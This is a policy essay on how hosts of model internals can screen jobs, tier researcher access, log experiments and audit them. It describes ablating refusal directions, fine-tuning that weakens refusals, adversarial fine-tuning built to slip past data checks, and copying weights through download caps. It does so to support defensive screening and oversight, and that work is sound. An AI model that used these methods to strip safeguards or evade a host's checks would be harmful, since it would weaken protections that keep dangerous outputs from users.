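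A host can learn little about an experiment's purpose from its operations alone. Suppose one team wants a model to rate job applications without regard to the applicant's sex, and another wants the model to stop refusing requests. Both might remove a direction from the model's activations. In each case, the host's software would receive a list of several thousand numbers and the same instruction to remove that pattern wherever it appears. Nothing in the list would indicate whether the numbers represent sex or refusal.

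A host could measure the refusal direction in its own model and compare each user's list with it. This would catch obvious cases without flagging the job-application team, but it would also flag some harmless users. Joad and colleagues found that the directions for different kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmless requests, partly resemble one another, so the check might well flag a team trying to stop a model from refusing questions about yoga. A close match should therefore lead the host to review the rest of the job rather than block it.

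The rest of the job usually gives a better idea of what the user wants.

| What the host sees | Study of bias | Study of refusal | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Remove a direction | Remove a direction | Remove a direction |
| Prompts | Job applications | A published set of harmful requests | Detailed requests on one dangerous subject |
| Outputs | Ratings | Harmful answers, or scores for them | Harmful answers |
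| Data leaving | A table of ratings | A refusal rate, perhaps some answers | The answers in full, or the direction itself |

The host can easily tell the study of bias from the other two by its prompts. Telling the study of refusal from the attack is harder, because both need the model to answer questions that it should refuse. Published test sets help, since software can recognise them word for word. A job that runs 100 standard requests and saves one percentage is probably research, while one that asks many detailed questions about one poison and saves every answer deserves a closer look. But a researcher who measures dangerous capabilities might submit that second job too. To tell the researcher from an attacker, the host has to know who the person is and what they said they would do, which is why DNA suppliers check the customer as well as the order.

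The host can run a suspicious job but hold back the results until someone has checked, just as a DNA supplier has to decide on an order before shipping it. An honest user waits longer but doesn't have to start again.

Any automatic check will miss some misuse, particularly by people who know how it works, so a provider should never rely on it alone.

Providers might reasonably keep some details of their screening private. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, list "strategic ambiguity" among their goals for DNA screening, meaning that a bad actor shouldn't easily be able to tell which suppliers would let an order through. Researchers do need to know which projects require review, so providers should publish what triggers one. They can also publish how often their software makes mistakes, but they don't have to publish the scores at which it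 raises an alarm.

### Goodfire's filtered menu

Goodfire, a company that builds tools for studying model internals, used a simpler method. It screened the options it offered users, so it didn't have to infer the purpose of each steering job from the numbers.

In December 2024 Goodfire offered access to the internals of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. It had trained a separate program to split the model's activations into features, which are patterns that often correspond to something recognisable, such as a style of writing. Users picked features from a menu and turned them up or down. In one demonstration, Goodfire turned up a feature until the model described the Andromeda galaxy in the voice of a pirate. The model got more facts wrong as the pirate voice grew stronger.

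Before opening its menu of features to users, Goodfire removed some of them. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* reports that it removed about 30 per cent for the small model and 3.5 per cent for the large one. These figures include inactive ("dead") features, which Goodfire would have removed anyway, so they are only an upper limit on the share removed for safety and don't show that the small model was more dangerous. Most of the harmful features related to graphic descriptions of crimes, which came from the real chat logs Goodfire used to train its program. In a separate safety statement, Goodfire says it removed features related to dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and also filtered what users typed and what the model wrote back.

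Safety researchers could ask for the missing features by email, and Goodfire promised to consider each request carefully. Neither account gives the number of people who asked or the number who got access. In February 2026 Goodfire shut down the demonstration and the programming interface, so outsiders can no longer test how well the filter worked.

A large advantage of filtering a menu is that the provider judges each feature only once, however many jobs use it. Users can also find out quickly whether a feature is allowed. But this method can't work for a service such as NDIF, whose users write their own operations and bring their own directions. It also depends on accurate labels, and Goodfire said it had not yet verified that features which seemed to represent distinct behaviours had distinct effects. The filter might allow a feature with a harmless name that weakens refusal, or block a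 feature describing a crime that a researcher needs to build a better filter.

The stakes were low in this case. Anyone could download both Llama models and study them without Goodfire's menu, and the company thought the leading open models of the time weren't capable enough for such tools to add meaningfully to biological risks. The filter probably did more to keep unpleasant material out of a public demonstration than to stop an attacker. That is a good reason to have one, but a provider of closed models can learn little from Goodfire's experience.

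### Training data and retrained models

In a fine-tuning job, the host sees the training examples, which software can read much more easily than a list of activations. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo to customers in August 2023, it said it would screen their training data with its ordinary moderation tool and a second checker built on GPT-4. OpenAI gave no error rates for either, so outsiders couldn't tell how many harmful jobs the checkers missed or how many harmless ones they blocked.

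Checking the data should catch people who openly train a model on harmful answers. It helps less when harmless examples weaken a model's refusals by accident. In those cases, the host needs the before-and-after test suggested for the study of job applications. Software could run it after every fine-tuning job, before the customer can download the retrained weights.

A failed test shows that the model now answers questions it used to refuse, but not whether the customer meant any harm. When the model is about to leave the host's systems, that change in behavior matters more than the customer's intention.

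### Nine catches among 2,009 flags

Even good software produces mostly false alarms when nearly all jobs are innocent. Suppose a host runs 100,000 jobs a year and ten of them are hostile. Its software flags 90 per cent of the hostile jobs and 2 per cent of the innocent ones. The sums are:

**hostile jobs flagged = 10 × 0.90 = 9**

**innocent jobs flagged = 99,990 × 0.02 ≈ 2,000**

A person then has to review about 2,009 flags to find nine hostile jobs, or one in every 223 flags. At 20 minutes per flag, this takes about 670 hours, or two-fifths of a full-time position.

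These inputs are all assumptions, and no research host seems to have published real figures. The 90 per cent figure may be optimistic. Monrad and colleagues want 90 per cent of DNA suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, but only by 2030, when the industry will have had two decades of practice. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Hostile jobs flagged | Total flags | Hours of review | Flags per hostile job found |
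|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9 | 2,009 | 670 | 223 |
| Detection falls to 50% | 5 | 2,005 | 668 | 401 |
| Detection rises to 99% | 9.9 | 2,010 | 670 | 203 |
| False alarms fall to 0.2% | 9 | 209 | 70 | 23 |
| False alarms rise to 10% | 9 | 10,008 | 3,336 | 1,112 |
| False alarms rise to 34% | 9 | 34,006 | 11,335 | 3,778 |
| 100 jobs are hostile | 90 | 2,088 | 696 | 23 |

The workload depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate, and better detection hardly affects it. A host that cuts the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent saves 600 hours without missing anything it would have caught before. The 34 per cent row uses the figure for BLAST. The study behind that figure measured something slightly different, and a host's software might do much better, but the row shows that a host that adapted a general-purpose tool without testing it first could need seven full-time reviewers.

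The figures in the table also depend on the reviewer recognising every hostile job the software flags. A reviewer who has just cleared 200 innocent jobs in a row may well clear a hostile one too. If the software flags nine of ten hostile jobs and the reviewer recognises only two in three of those, the host stops six.

Grouping the flags by project would help most. One project often sends many versions of the same job, so a project that sets off one false alarm will probably set off dozens. If the 2,000 false alarms came from 40 projects, a reviewer could spend an hour on each project and an hour on each hostile job, and finish in about 50 hours instead of 670. The host would have to review a project again only if it began sending a different kind of job.

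Researchers can also reduce the load. American guidance from 2023 encouraged customers to tell suppliers in advance when an order contained a dangerous sequence, and to send evidence of a legitimate use. A host could likewise let users attach an approved proposal to their jobs. The software would compare each job with the proposal, and a person would look only at jobs that didn't match.

Whether the remaining work is worth paying for depends on the model. At the $100 an hour assumed for proposal review, 670 hours cost $67,000, or about $7,400 for each hostile job flagged. If each of those jobs came from a different attacker, and stopping the job stopped the attacker, then by the earlier illustrative figures each one stopped would prevent an average of $100 of harm with a small open-weight model, $10,000 with a large one and $100,000 with a closed frontier model. Screening would therefore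 be a waste of money for the small model, roughly break even for the large one and pay for itself many times over for the closed one. With false alarms at 34 per cent, though, each hostile job flagged would cost about $126,000, and screening would lose money even for the closed model until its provider fixed the software.

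## Giving deeper access to vetted researchers

When software can't distinguish a researcher from an attacker, the provider has to judge the person, and tiered access lets it do so in advance. A vetted team can then run experiments that would trigger an alert if an unvetted user submitted them.

### What a tier can change

Access can differ between tiers in at least five ways.

| Setting | For a stranger | For a vetted researcher |
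|---|---|---|
| Operations | Read activations, steer from a menu | Steer freely, ablate, fine-tune |
| Model | Small open-weight models | Closed models, or versions trained without refusals |
| Outputs | A filter removes harmful answers | The researcher reads every answer |
| What may leave | Scores and summary figures | Activations, directions, sometimes weights |
| Identification | An email address | Government ID, an employer, references |

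A provider that is strict about one setting can relax another. For example, it can let someone it knows little about ablate refusal if it returns only refusal rates. But if it lets people download altered weights, the identity check is almost the only protection left.

The idea goes back to *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which used the term for letting people use a model without possessing it. The paper distinguishes use controls, which govern who may use a system and for what, from modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls. A developer can build use controls into the model or into the procedure for getting an account. OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example of structured access, because people needed approval to use it and never received the weights.

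Shevlane thought that holding back part of a model's code or files was a poor alternative. Microsoft researchers had tried it with a chatbot called DialoGPT, whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, so users could do nothing with it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it.

A provider that hosts model internals fits this scheme awkwardly, because its users come to modify the model. Shevlane suggested that users could make authorised changes at arm's length and that academics could run interpretability tests on private models. But someone then has to decide which changes to authorise, and for whom.

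### Three levels for outside evaluators

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to the most capable models but doesn't specify what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each including everything in the one before.

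| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Text, including from versions without refusals and with filters off | Fine-tuning on any data, the probabilities of possible next words, filter responses | Activations, gradients, custom training objectives, the filters themselves |
| Information | Outline of training topics, list of safeguards | How the developer ran its own tests | Full internal test reports, detailed breakdown of training data |
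| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Main benefit | Finds obvious weaknesses | Draws out hidden abilities, gives firmer estimates | Finds abilities and weaknesses that other methods miss |
| Main security risk | A malicious evaluator could use the version without refusals | Leaked methods for getting past safeguards; word probabilities can reveal the model's design | Easier reverse engineering, possibly of some weights |
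| Suggested use | Minor updates, low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Cases where the release decision depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues think developers can control most of these risks with hosted interfaces, confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire, and records of what each evaluator did. They consider level 2 clearly feasible for the companies.

The levels are a good guide to how much an evaluator can learn, but a worse guide to how much harm an untrustworthy one could do. Someone at level 1 already has a frontier model without refusals or filters, which is what an attacker would hope to get by ablating refusal. Moving up to level 3 mostly exposes the developer's trade secrets, though stolen weights would endanger everyone. So a host that worries mainly about misuse should do most of its vetting before level 1, and shouldn't assume that text-only access is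 safe.

When the proposal appeared in January 2026, outside evaluators had much less than level 3 access. According to Charnock and colleagues, none had tried level 3 on a closed model. The evaluation group Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Government institutes have had deeper access to safeguards than to the models behind them. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their filters to attack, along with details such as the filters' scores and known weaknesses. This kind of access depends on an agreement between a company and a government body, and ordinary researchers have no way to apply for it.

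### How the companies vet people now

OpenAI and Anthropic take applications for their cybersecurity programmes, which make models less likely to refuse vetted security workers. Neither company's rules mention access to activations, gradients or weights, but the programmes are still the best working examples of access tiers that relax a model's safeguards.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October. OpenAI runs two, called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

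| Tier | Who can apply | Target for a decision | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Two days | Malware analysis, checking and confirming software flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer | Authorised test attacks, writing attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | None set | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids |
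| OpenAI, Blue | Individuals and organisations | Not published | Fewer refusals on some models |
| OpenAI, Red | Organisations | Not published | Fewer refusals on more models, plus specialised hacking models |

An individual applying for Anthropic's lowest tier shows a government photo ID, describes the work, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations that want Red Team access must also attest that they run background checks and control their staff's devices, and send evidence of their expertise. The US government helps review every application for the top tier. At every tier, Anthropic keeps users' data to look for misuse, though it exempts some organisations, and it bans certain activities, including extortion and attacks meant to cause physical damage.

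Research hosts could copy several of these details. An applicant who asks for a high tier but qualifies for a lower one gets the lower one while the review continues. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days. A small testing firm without the usual accreditations can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. Assembling this evidence takes some effort, but a little-known firm can do it.

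OpenAI's treatment of individuals shows the risk of relying on automatic identity checks. An individual needs a paid plan, a physical security key and a successful identity check. OpenAI tells applicants that its support staff can't overturn or explain a failed check. After discovering a technical error in its verification process, the company removed access from the people affected and asked them to reapply, with no guarantee of regaining it. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes passing the identity check and still being refused, although Anthropic had accepted the same person immediately. This is one person's account, but applicants can't correct a mistake without knowing why they were refused.

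How much OpenAI trusts a user also depends on the model. Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but on GPT-6.2 Astra the standard safeguards apply to everyone below Red. This seems right, because the same person's mistake or bad intentions could do more damage with a stronger model.

Thinking Machines has loosened its controls on Tinker, its fine-tuning service. Tinker launched in October 2025 as a closed beta, and The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker* reported that interested users could join a waitlist, which lets a company choose its users. Thinking Machines gave up that control on December 12, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025). The company's announcement, Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, states, "Everybody can use Tinker now."

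Under the January 2026 terms, Thinking Machines may let customers download the weights of certain open models, including versions they have altered. The company may monitor what customers do but has no obligation to. Vetting would have achieved little for small models, but by the time the waitlist ended, Tinker also offered Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion weights. Few people could retrain a model that large on their own equipment, so an identity check might have stopped someone from retraining it.

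In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab released its own model, Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that anyone can download the weights or fine-tune the model on Tinker. The company's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids users to remove the model's safeguards to produce prohibited content. It has no exception for safety research, although the company can agree to one in writing. Researchers could therefore break the policy if they tested how well Inkling's refusals survive tampering and collected harmful answers to measure this.

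Thinking Machines Lab supports safety research with grants of up to $50,000 in Tinker credits. Its *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) excludes most government employees, which presumably rules out AISI staff. Applicants must accept that their proposals may become public, and grantees need the company's written approval before they publish work based on its materials. The approval requirement is bad for research on safeguards, because the company could hold back a finding merely for being embarrassing.

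### The anthrax letters

Biologists have vetted people for longer, and with higher stakes. In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Congress responded by restricting who could work with "select agents", the pathogens and toxins the government considers most dangerous.

Anyone who wants access to a select agent in the United States needs a security risk assessment from the FBI. The FBI searches its databases for a fixed set of disqualifying facts, such as a serious criminal charge, unlawful drug use, commitment to a mental institution, or citizenship of a country that the US government says sponsors terrorism. Approval lasts up to three years. For the most dangerous agents, which include anthrax, the employer must also judge whether the person is suitable and keep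 watching for signs of trouble.

The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Ivins had government clearance and decades of experience, and he helped investigators analyse the letters. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared charges, so the case never went to trial.

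Part of that case rested on genetic similarities between the spores in the letters and a flask in Ivins's care. A committee of the National Academies reviewed the science and reported in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. It found the link to the flask weaker than the Justice Department had stated. The committee did not examine the rest of the evidence or give an opinion on Ivins's guilt.

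If the FBI was right about Ivins, almost any vetting scheme would have put the attacker in its top tier. The database search introduced after the attacks might not have stopped him either, since it looks for a short list of recorded facts. A panel of psychiatrists concluded in 2011 that Ivins's psychiatric history would have disqualified him if anyone had examined it properly, which supports continuing assessment by the employer. But a provider of model internals can't keep assessing a user on another continent whom it has never met.

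If the FBI was wrong, investigators spent years investigating a small group of cleared people, with access to their laboratories, and still accused the wrong person. Either way, a provider should keep checking researchers' jobs even after they pass a background check.

### Approving a person for one purpose

NIH uses a different kind of vetting for dbGaP, its database of genetic and health information from research volunteers. Anyone can read the summaries. To get data on individuals, a senior researcher describes a project, an official at the researcher's institution signs the request, and an NIH committee checks that the project fits what the volunteers agreed to. The approval covers only that project.

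This has worked at a reasonable scale. NIH staff reported in 2014 that dbGaP had given 2,221 investigators access to data from 304 studies since 2007, and that they had published 924 papers using it. There have been violations. In 2009 a Yale team published a paper while the scientists who had collected the data still had the exclusive right to publish on it, and the journal retracted the paper. That breach did little harm to the volunteers, and it was easy to spot because the evidence was a published paper. Private misuse of the data would be much harder to catch.

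A dbGaP committee has an easier decision than a provider, because it can compare the project with a consent form. Even so, dbGaP's practice of approving a person for a stated purpose seems to suit model internals better than a general clearance, because the provider can then compare each job with that purpose.

### Who gets shut out

Every check on identity or employment excludes some honest people. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers can't apply to dbGaP in their own names. Individuals can't apply for the higher Anthropic tiers or for Daybreak Red, however skilled they are. Only people with an American affiliation or collaborator can use NDIF's federally funded machines. Small institutions may have nobody whose job is to sign the required forms.

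Other researchers cannot get access because of their nationality or location. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Since April 2025, NIH has refused to share its controlled genetic data with institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, regardless of who is asking. The July 2026 policy on dangerous pathogen research exempts computational work unless the project involves listed countries, institutions or people.

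There are decent reasons for some of this. An employer can discipline a researcher and usually knows whether the researcher is a real person. A government can pressure scientists in its own country without a provider being able to tell. Sanctions law may also require a provider to refuse some applicants, and Thinking Machines accordingly turns away people on sanctions lists and residents of embargoed countries.

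When the provider has a choice, the benefits and drawbacks of restricting access depend on the model. Keeping a student in Shanghai away from NDIF's copies of the Chinese DeepSeek models protects nothing, because the student can download them. The student may not, however, have a machine big enough to run the largest.

An invented example shows what a ban on unaffiliated users might achieve. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a host and 200 of them have no institution. Ten of the 1,000 are hostile, and six of those ten are among the 200. A ban would stop six attackers and exclude 194 honest researchers, while the other four attackers would get in with their university email addresses. With the average harm per attacker assumed for automated screening, the sums are:

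| Model | Harm prevented by the ban | Per honest researcher excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight | $600 | $3 |
| Large open-weight | $60,000 | $309 |
| Closed frontier | $600,000 | $3,093 |

A researcher's access is surely worth more than $3, and probably more than $309. The closed model is a closer call, particularly as one exceptional attacker could make the average far too low. But the provider also has options between a ban and no check. If requiring a referee and a written plan would stop four of the six attackers and put off only 20 of the honest applicants, it would prevent $400,000 of harm from the closed model, or about $20,000 for each honest researcher lost. Compared with a ban, the provider would keep two-thirds of the benefit and lose about a tenth as many honest researchers.

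### A three-tier scheme

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose sorting AI systems into three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. The first allows anonymous users, the second requires registration and some identity checks, and the third admits only vetted organisations and purposes. The most useful rule here is that a harmless stated purpose can't move a capable system down a tier. Toh and Jain want regulators to run the scheme, but a host that needs rules today will have to write its own.

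Their tiers belong mainly to the system. A research host also has to consider what the user will change and take away, so its tiers might look like this:

| | Open | Identified | Approved project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Anyone with an account | Anyone who passes an identity check and has an employer or referee | An identified user with an approved plan |
| Models | Small open-weight models | Large open-weight models as well; closed models for reading only | Closed models as well |
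| Operations | All | All, on open-weight models | Those in the plan |
| Answers | Unfiltered | Filtered for weapons and hacking | Unfiltered on the subjects in the plan |
| What may leave | Anything | Measurements from any model; other files from open-weight models if they don't weaken refusals | What the plan lists, but never a closed model's weights |
| Target for a decision | Minutes | Two days | Two weeks |

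The waiting times are the same as Anthropic's targets for its two lower tiers, and a host would have to find out whether it could meet them. The open tier is deliberately generous because restrictions on small models prevent little harm. An identified user who needs something outside that column, such as a copy of a large model with weakened refusals, can submit a plan. Sanctions law overrides the first row where it applies.

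Two invented examples show how the scheme would treat applicants. Wanjiru is a master's student in Nairobi whose university has nobody working on model internals. She suspects that a closed model uses a weaker mechanism to refuse harmful requests in Swahili than in English. She opens an account and tests the idea on a small open-weight model the same afternoon. A month later she has results, and a researcher in another country reads them and agrees to be her referee. She shows her passport, waits two days and repeats the work on a large open-weight model.

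Wanjiru has to submit a plan for the closed model because she needs to ablate directions in it. She proposes to use a published set of harmful requests, translated into Swahili, and to export only refusal rates. The host's software wouldn't recognise the translations, so the reviewers ask her to file them in advance. Then they approve the project. Nothing she exports could help anyone disable a safeguard. The only extra step she faced for lacking a well-known employer was an email to a referee.

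Keller is a toxicologist with a security clearance at a government laboratory. He asks for a copy of the same closed model, with its refusals removed, to run on the laboratory's computers. His identity check takes minutes and his referees are excellent, but the host refuses because the weights can't leave its servers. It offers him hosted access instead, and he agrees to a plan for measuring what information the model contains about 200 industrial chemicals.

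Three weeks later, Keller's jobs begin to send the model detailed questions about a single nerve agent and save every answer in full. The software compares the jobs with his plan and holds the results, and a reviewer calls the laboratory. If the laboratory has given him a new assignment, his manager can confirm it and he can amend the plan within a day or two. If nobody there knows about the new work, the host suspends his account and keeps the answers.

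## Logging experiments and auditing them afterwards

The host could question Keller's jobs because it had kept both his plan and a record of what he sent. Most jobs never reach a reviewer, so if somebody questions one later, the host has only its records to rely on.

### What a useful record holds

A good record lets a doubtful reader repeat the experiment. It should show who ran the job, on which version of which model, with which operations and prompts, and what data left the host's systems. It also has to include any numbers the user supplied, because without them the instruction to remove a direction looks the same in a study of bias and in an attack.

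NDIF could keep most of this with little extra work, because it ties each account to a login at a research institution and the intervention graph already describes the operations. It doesn't seem to have published a rule on how long it keeps the account information or the graphs.

A host doesn't need to store the activations, which can fill many disks, because it can rerun the graph to get them again. This requires keeping the old model, so a provider that replaces its closed model every few months has to archive each version that people experimented on. For files that leave its servers, the host can keep a fingerprint, a short code computed from a file's contents. If an altered model appears on Hugging Face, the host can check whether it released that exact file, though any change to the file produces a different fingerprint.

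The November 2026 policy on synthetic DNA requires suppliers to keep records for eight years. Records about model internals lose their value sooner, since open-weight models seem to catch up with a closed one within about a year. But records may be needed years later, as in the Wuhan case described below, where NIH asked for laboratory notebooks about two and a half to four and a half years after the work. A reasonable compromise would be to keep full records of work on closed and large models for five years, then only the user's name, the model and the fingerprints for another three. For small open-weight models, a few months would be enough, because an audit could prevent almost nothing.

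### Who may read the records

A doctoral student who works on a new method for six months may send a host several hundred jobs, most of which fail. Anyone who reads the log learns which ideas work and which to skip long before the paper appears. If the host also employs people who study model internals, the student is giving a competitor a record of unpublished research.

Bau similarly argues that companies building products on large models are reluctant to show their training data and inventions to the model's developer, who may become a rival. Bau proposes a network of hosts. Some would offer technical protection for closed models, and others would be neutral third parties with no reason to compete with either side. The NSF-funded service would be the first neutral host.

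NDIF is probably neutral between companies, but its neutrality between academics is less clear because Bau's own group studies model internals. A rival group might prefer a host run by a computing centre that does no research in the field.

Some commercial hosts protect their customers' privacy by keeping very little data. DeepInfra generally logs only details such as a request's ID number, cost and settings, though it reserves the right to look at a small portion of requests. In *AI Data Privacy*, DigitalOcean promises not to store inputs to or outputs from other companies' models. It adds that OpenAI's zero-retention policy keeps customers' content out of the logs used to monitor abuse. But an auditor who has only ID numbers and costs can't tell whether an experiment studied grammar or removed a model's refusals.

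A research host could encrypt everything it logs and open a project's record only after an automated flag, a complaint or a random draw. Two people from outside the host's research staff would have to agree to open it, and the host would tell the researcher afterwards unless it was still investigating. If only summary figures have left the host, a random audit can wait until the paper is published, because the delay adds little risk. NDIF already asks users to email when they publish, so it would often know the publication date.

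### Limits on outgoing data

Bau's cap on outgoing data, meant to stop people from stealing closed models, has to apply to all users combined. A model the size of the largest Llama takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. If each user may download 1 gigabyte a day, a thief with one account needs more than two years to copy it, but a thief with 100 accounts needs about eight days. Under a shared cap of 5 gigabytes a day, copying the model would take at least 162 days and use up the allowance of honest users, who would complain long before it finished.

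A refusal direction of 16,000 numbers takes up only about 32 kilobytes, so no workable cap on the size of exported data would stop it. The host has to restrict the kind of data instead. For example, it could let users export percentages and short tables freely but hold any list as long as the model's activation vectors until someone has checked it.

### When an audit comes too late

An audit takes place after an experiment has produced its result. By then, people may already have learned a method that the experiment produced, and nobody can retrieve an altered model that has left the host's systems. How much this matters depends on which method or model got out.

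| What an auditor finds two months later | What the host can still do |
|---|---|
| A user removed refusals from a small public model | Nothing useful, but altered copies were already public |
| A user altered a closed model and took away only refusal rates | Delete the altered model and close the account |
| A user took away harmful answers | Close the account and warn the authorities |
| A user found text that defeats a closed model's refusals | Tell the developer, who can retrain the model or add a filter |
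| A user downloaded an altered copy of a large model | Almost nothing |

In the first two cases, an audit is about as good as a review beforehand, and it doesn't make anyone wait. It is less effective in the third and fourth. Speed matters most in the fourth, because the developer can't fix a weakness it hasn't heard about. In the last case, an audit offers almost no protection, though it may show the host how to prevent the next case.

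A provider should therefore check an altered model before it leaves the provider's systems, and rely on later audits for work whose results stay there. This won't cover everything, because a researcher can read an answer on the screen and remember it, regardless of the rules on files.

### The NIH grant for research in Wuhan

In 2014 NIH began funding a study of how bat coronaviruses might start to infect people. The grant went to EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit in New York, which paid the Wuhan Institute of Virology to do part of the work. Some of that work involved hybrid viruses.

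In May 2016 NIH warned EcoHealth that the research might fall under the 2014 funding pause. EcoHealth replied that the hybrids were very unlikely to be dangerous, and offered to stop and report if any grew past set limits. In July NIH decided that the pause didn't apply, and made the offer a condition of the grant. In 2018 it decided that the 2017 test for pandemic pathogens didn't apply either, and kept a limit on growth. EcoHealth had therefore proposed the safeguard on its own work, which isn't necessarily a fault, since it knew the experiment best.

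These decisions led to a shouting match at a Senate hearing in July 2021. Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded "gain-of-function" research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute responsible for the grant, denied it. Both had a case by their own definitions. As Epstein explains, Paul meant research that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant research that met the official test for extra review.

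The argument was bitter because the COVID-19 pandemic began in the same city. Epstein (2025) found no definitive evidence for either a natural or a laboratory origin. NIH maintains that the viruses in this project were too genetically different to have become the pandemic virus. Monitoring of the project failed regardless of how the pandemic began.

*The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General, describes those failures. EcoHealth owed NIH a progress report by the end of September 2019 but submitted it nearly two years late, in August 2021, after NIH finally asked for it that July. HHS rules required NIH to follow up on a missing report within 30 days. The report had been in NIH's online system, marked as a draft, since July 2019.

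NIH staff read the report and concluded that a virus had grown past the limit and that EcoHealth should have told them immediately. EcoHealth disagreed on almost every point. It said that NIH's system had locked it out, that the growth wasn't enhanced, and that it had already described the same experiment in the previous year's report. The auditors found no evidence that EcoHealth had told NIH about a lockout, and they did not judge the science.

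NIH couldn't tell whether the two reports described one experiment or two, so in November 2021 it asked for the original notebooks and electronic files. EcoHealth was entitled to see them under its contract, and its staff had met the Wuhan researchers in person at least 20 times before the pandemic, but the Wuhan institute didn't hand them over. The auditors were able to check EcoHealth's accounts, where they found $89,171 of improper spending, including a $5 alcoholic drink on a 2015 hotel bill.

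The condition was also vague, because NIH had demanded "immediate notification" without defining how or by when. EcoHealth thought an annual report was enough. The auditors rejected that reading but faulted NIH for wording that allowed it. The HHS Office of Inspector General described a similar problem with missing paperwork among foreign grant recipients generally in *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Receive 81 of 109 Required Audit Reports*.

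A provider that hosts model internals avoids the worst of these problems because it holds the equivalent of the notebooks and can measure for itself whether a model has passed a limit. But it could easily repeat the other mistake of collecting information that nobody looks at. Each condition on a project needs a named staff member to check it by a set date or, better, software that stops the job when the model passes the limit.

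### Random audits

The 2026 U.S. government policy on pathogen research relies heavily on scientists' written attestations, so the government needs a way to find false ones. Each year, the new review board may randomly audit up to 25 per cent of the negative attestations, which are statements that a project is not dangerous. The words "may" and "up to" allow the board to audit none.

At the full rate, a single false statement has a 25 per cent chance of landing in the sample. If there are five, the chance that the sample misses all of them is 0.75 multiplied by itself five times:

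**chance of catching at least one = 1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76%**

That figure is less reassuring if the five false statements come from five different laboratories, because the audit will catch only one or two of them on average. If they all come from one laboratory, catching one gives the board a reason to read the other four. Random audits are therefore much better at catching a laboratory that lies repeatedly than one that lies once.

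The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise false statements. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested something similar for AI in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, where they asked the AI model Claude Sonnet 4 to audit 13 retrained models. Eight of these came from attacks designed to get past ordinary checks of the training data, and five were harmless. The auditor could read the training data, question the model before and after retraining, and run tests on it. It caught 56.2 per cent of the harmful cases at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

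The false-alarm figure is uncertain because it comes from 100 audits of five harmless models, so 1 per cent is a single audit. Today's models may also be better auditors than one from 2025. The comparison between methods is probably more durable. At the same alarm setting, the auditor caught 23.1 per cent when it could only read the training data and 19.4 per cent when it could only run a standard safety test. A host that stores the data but deletes the retrained model will therefore make its auditors' job much harder.

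The table shows what happens to the arithmetic if human auditors of written statements did no better than this one.

| Share audited | Share of false statements recognised | One false statement | At least one of five | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 25% | 76% | 94% |
| 25% | 56.2% | 14% | 53% | 78% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 5% | 56.2% | 3% | 13% | 25% |

Biologists who audit attestations may find it even harder, because they compare a statement with a written proposal, and the policy is vague enough for a scientist and an auditor to disagree honestly about whether the statement was false.

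A host can audit risky projects at a higher rate than others. Suppose it has 500 projects a year, 100 of which are risky because they alter a large or closed model. Auditing a quarter of all projects takes 125 audits. If the host audits 60 of the risky projects and 20 of the other 400, it does 80 audits, and the chance of auditing a risky project whose researchers are dishonest rises from 25 to 60 per cent. At three hours per audit, the time falls from 375 hours to 240. The 20 audits of apparently safe projects are worth keeping because they show the host what its software and its trigger have missed.

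### Sanctions and appeals

Audits deter misuse only if people who are caught face consequences. AI companies' usage rules typically allow them to limit a user's requests or close the account, but outsiders have known little about how often they do either. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* draws on a 2023 survey of ten leading developers. All ten published their rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. The companies may have improved since then, but OpenAI's refusal to explain failed identity checks suggests that the practice of withholding reasons continues.

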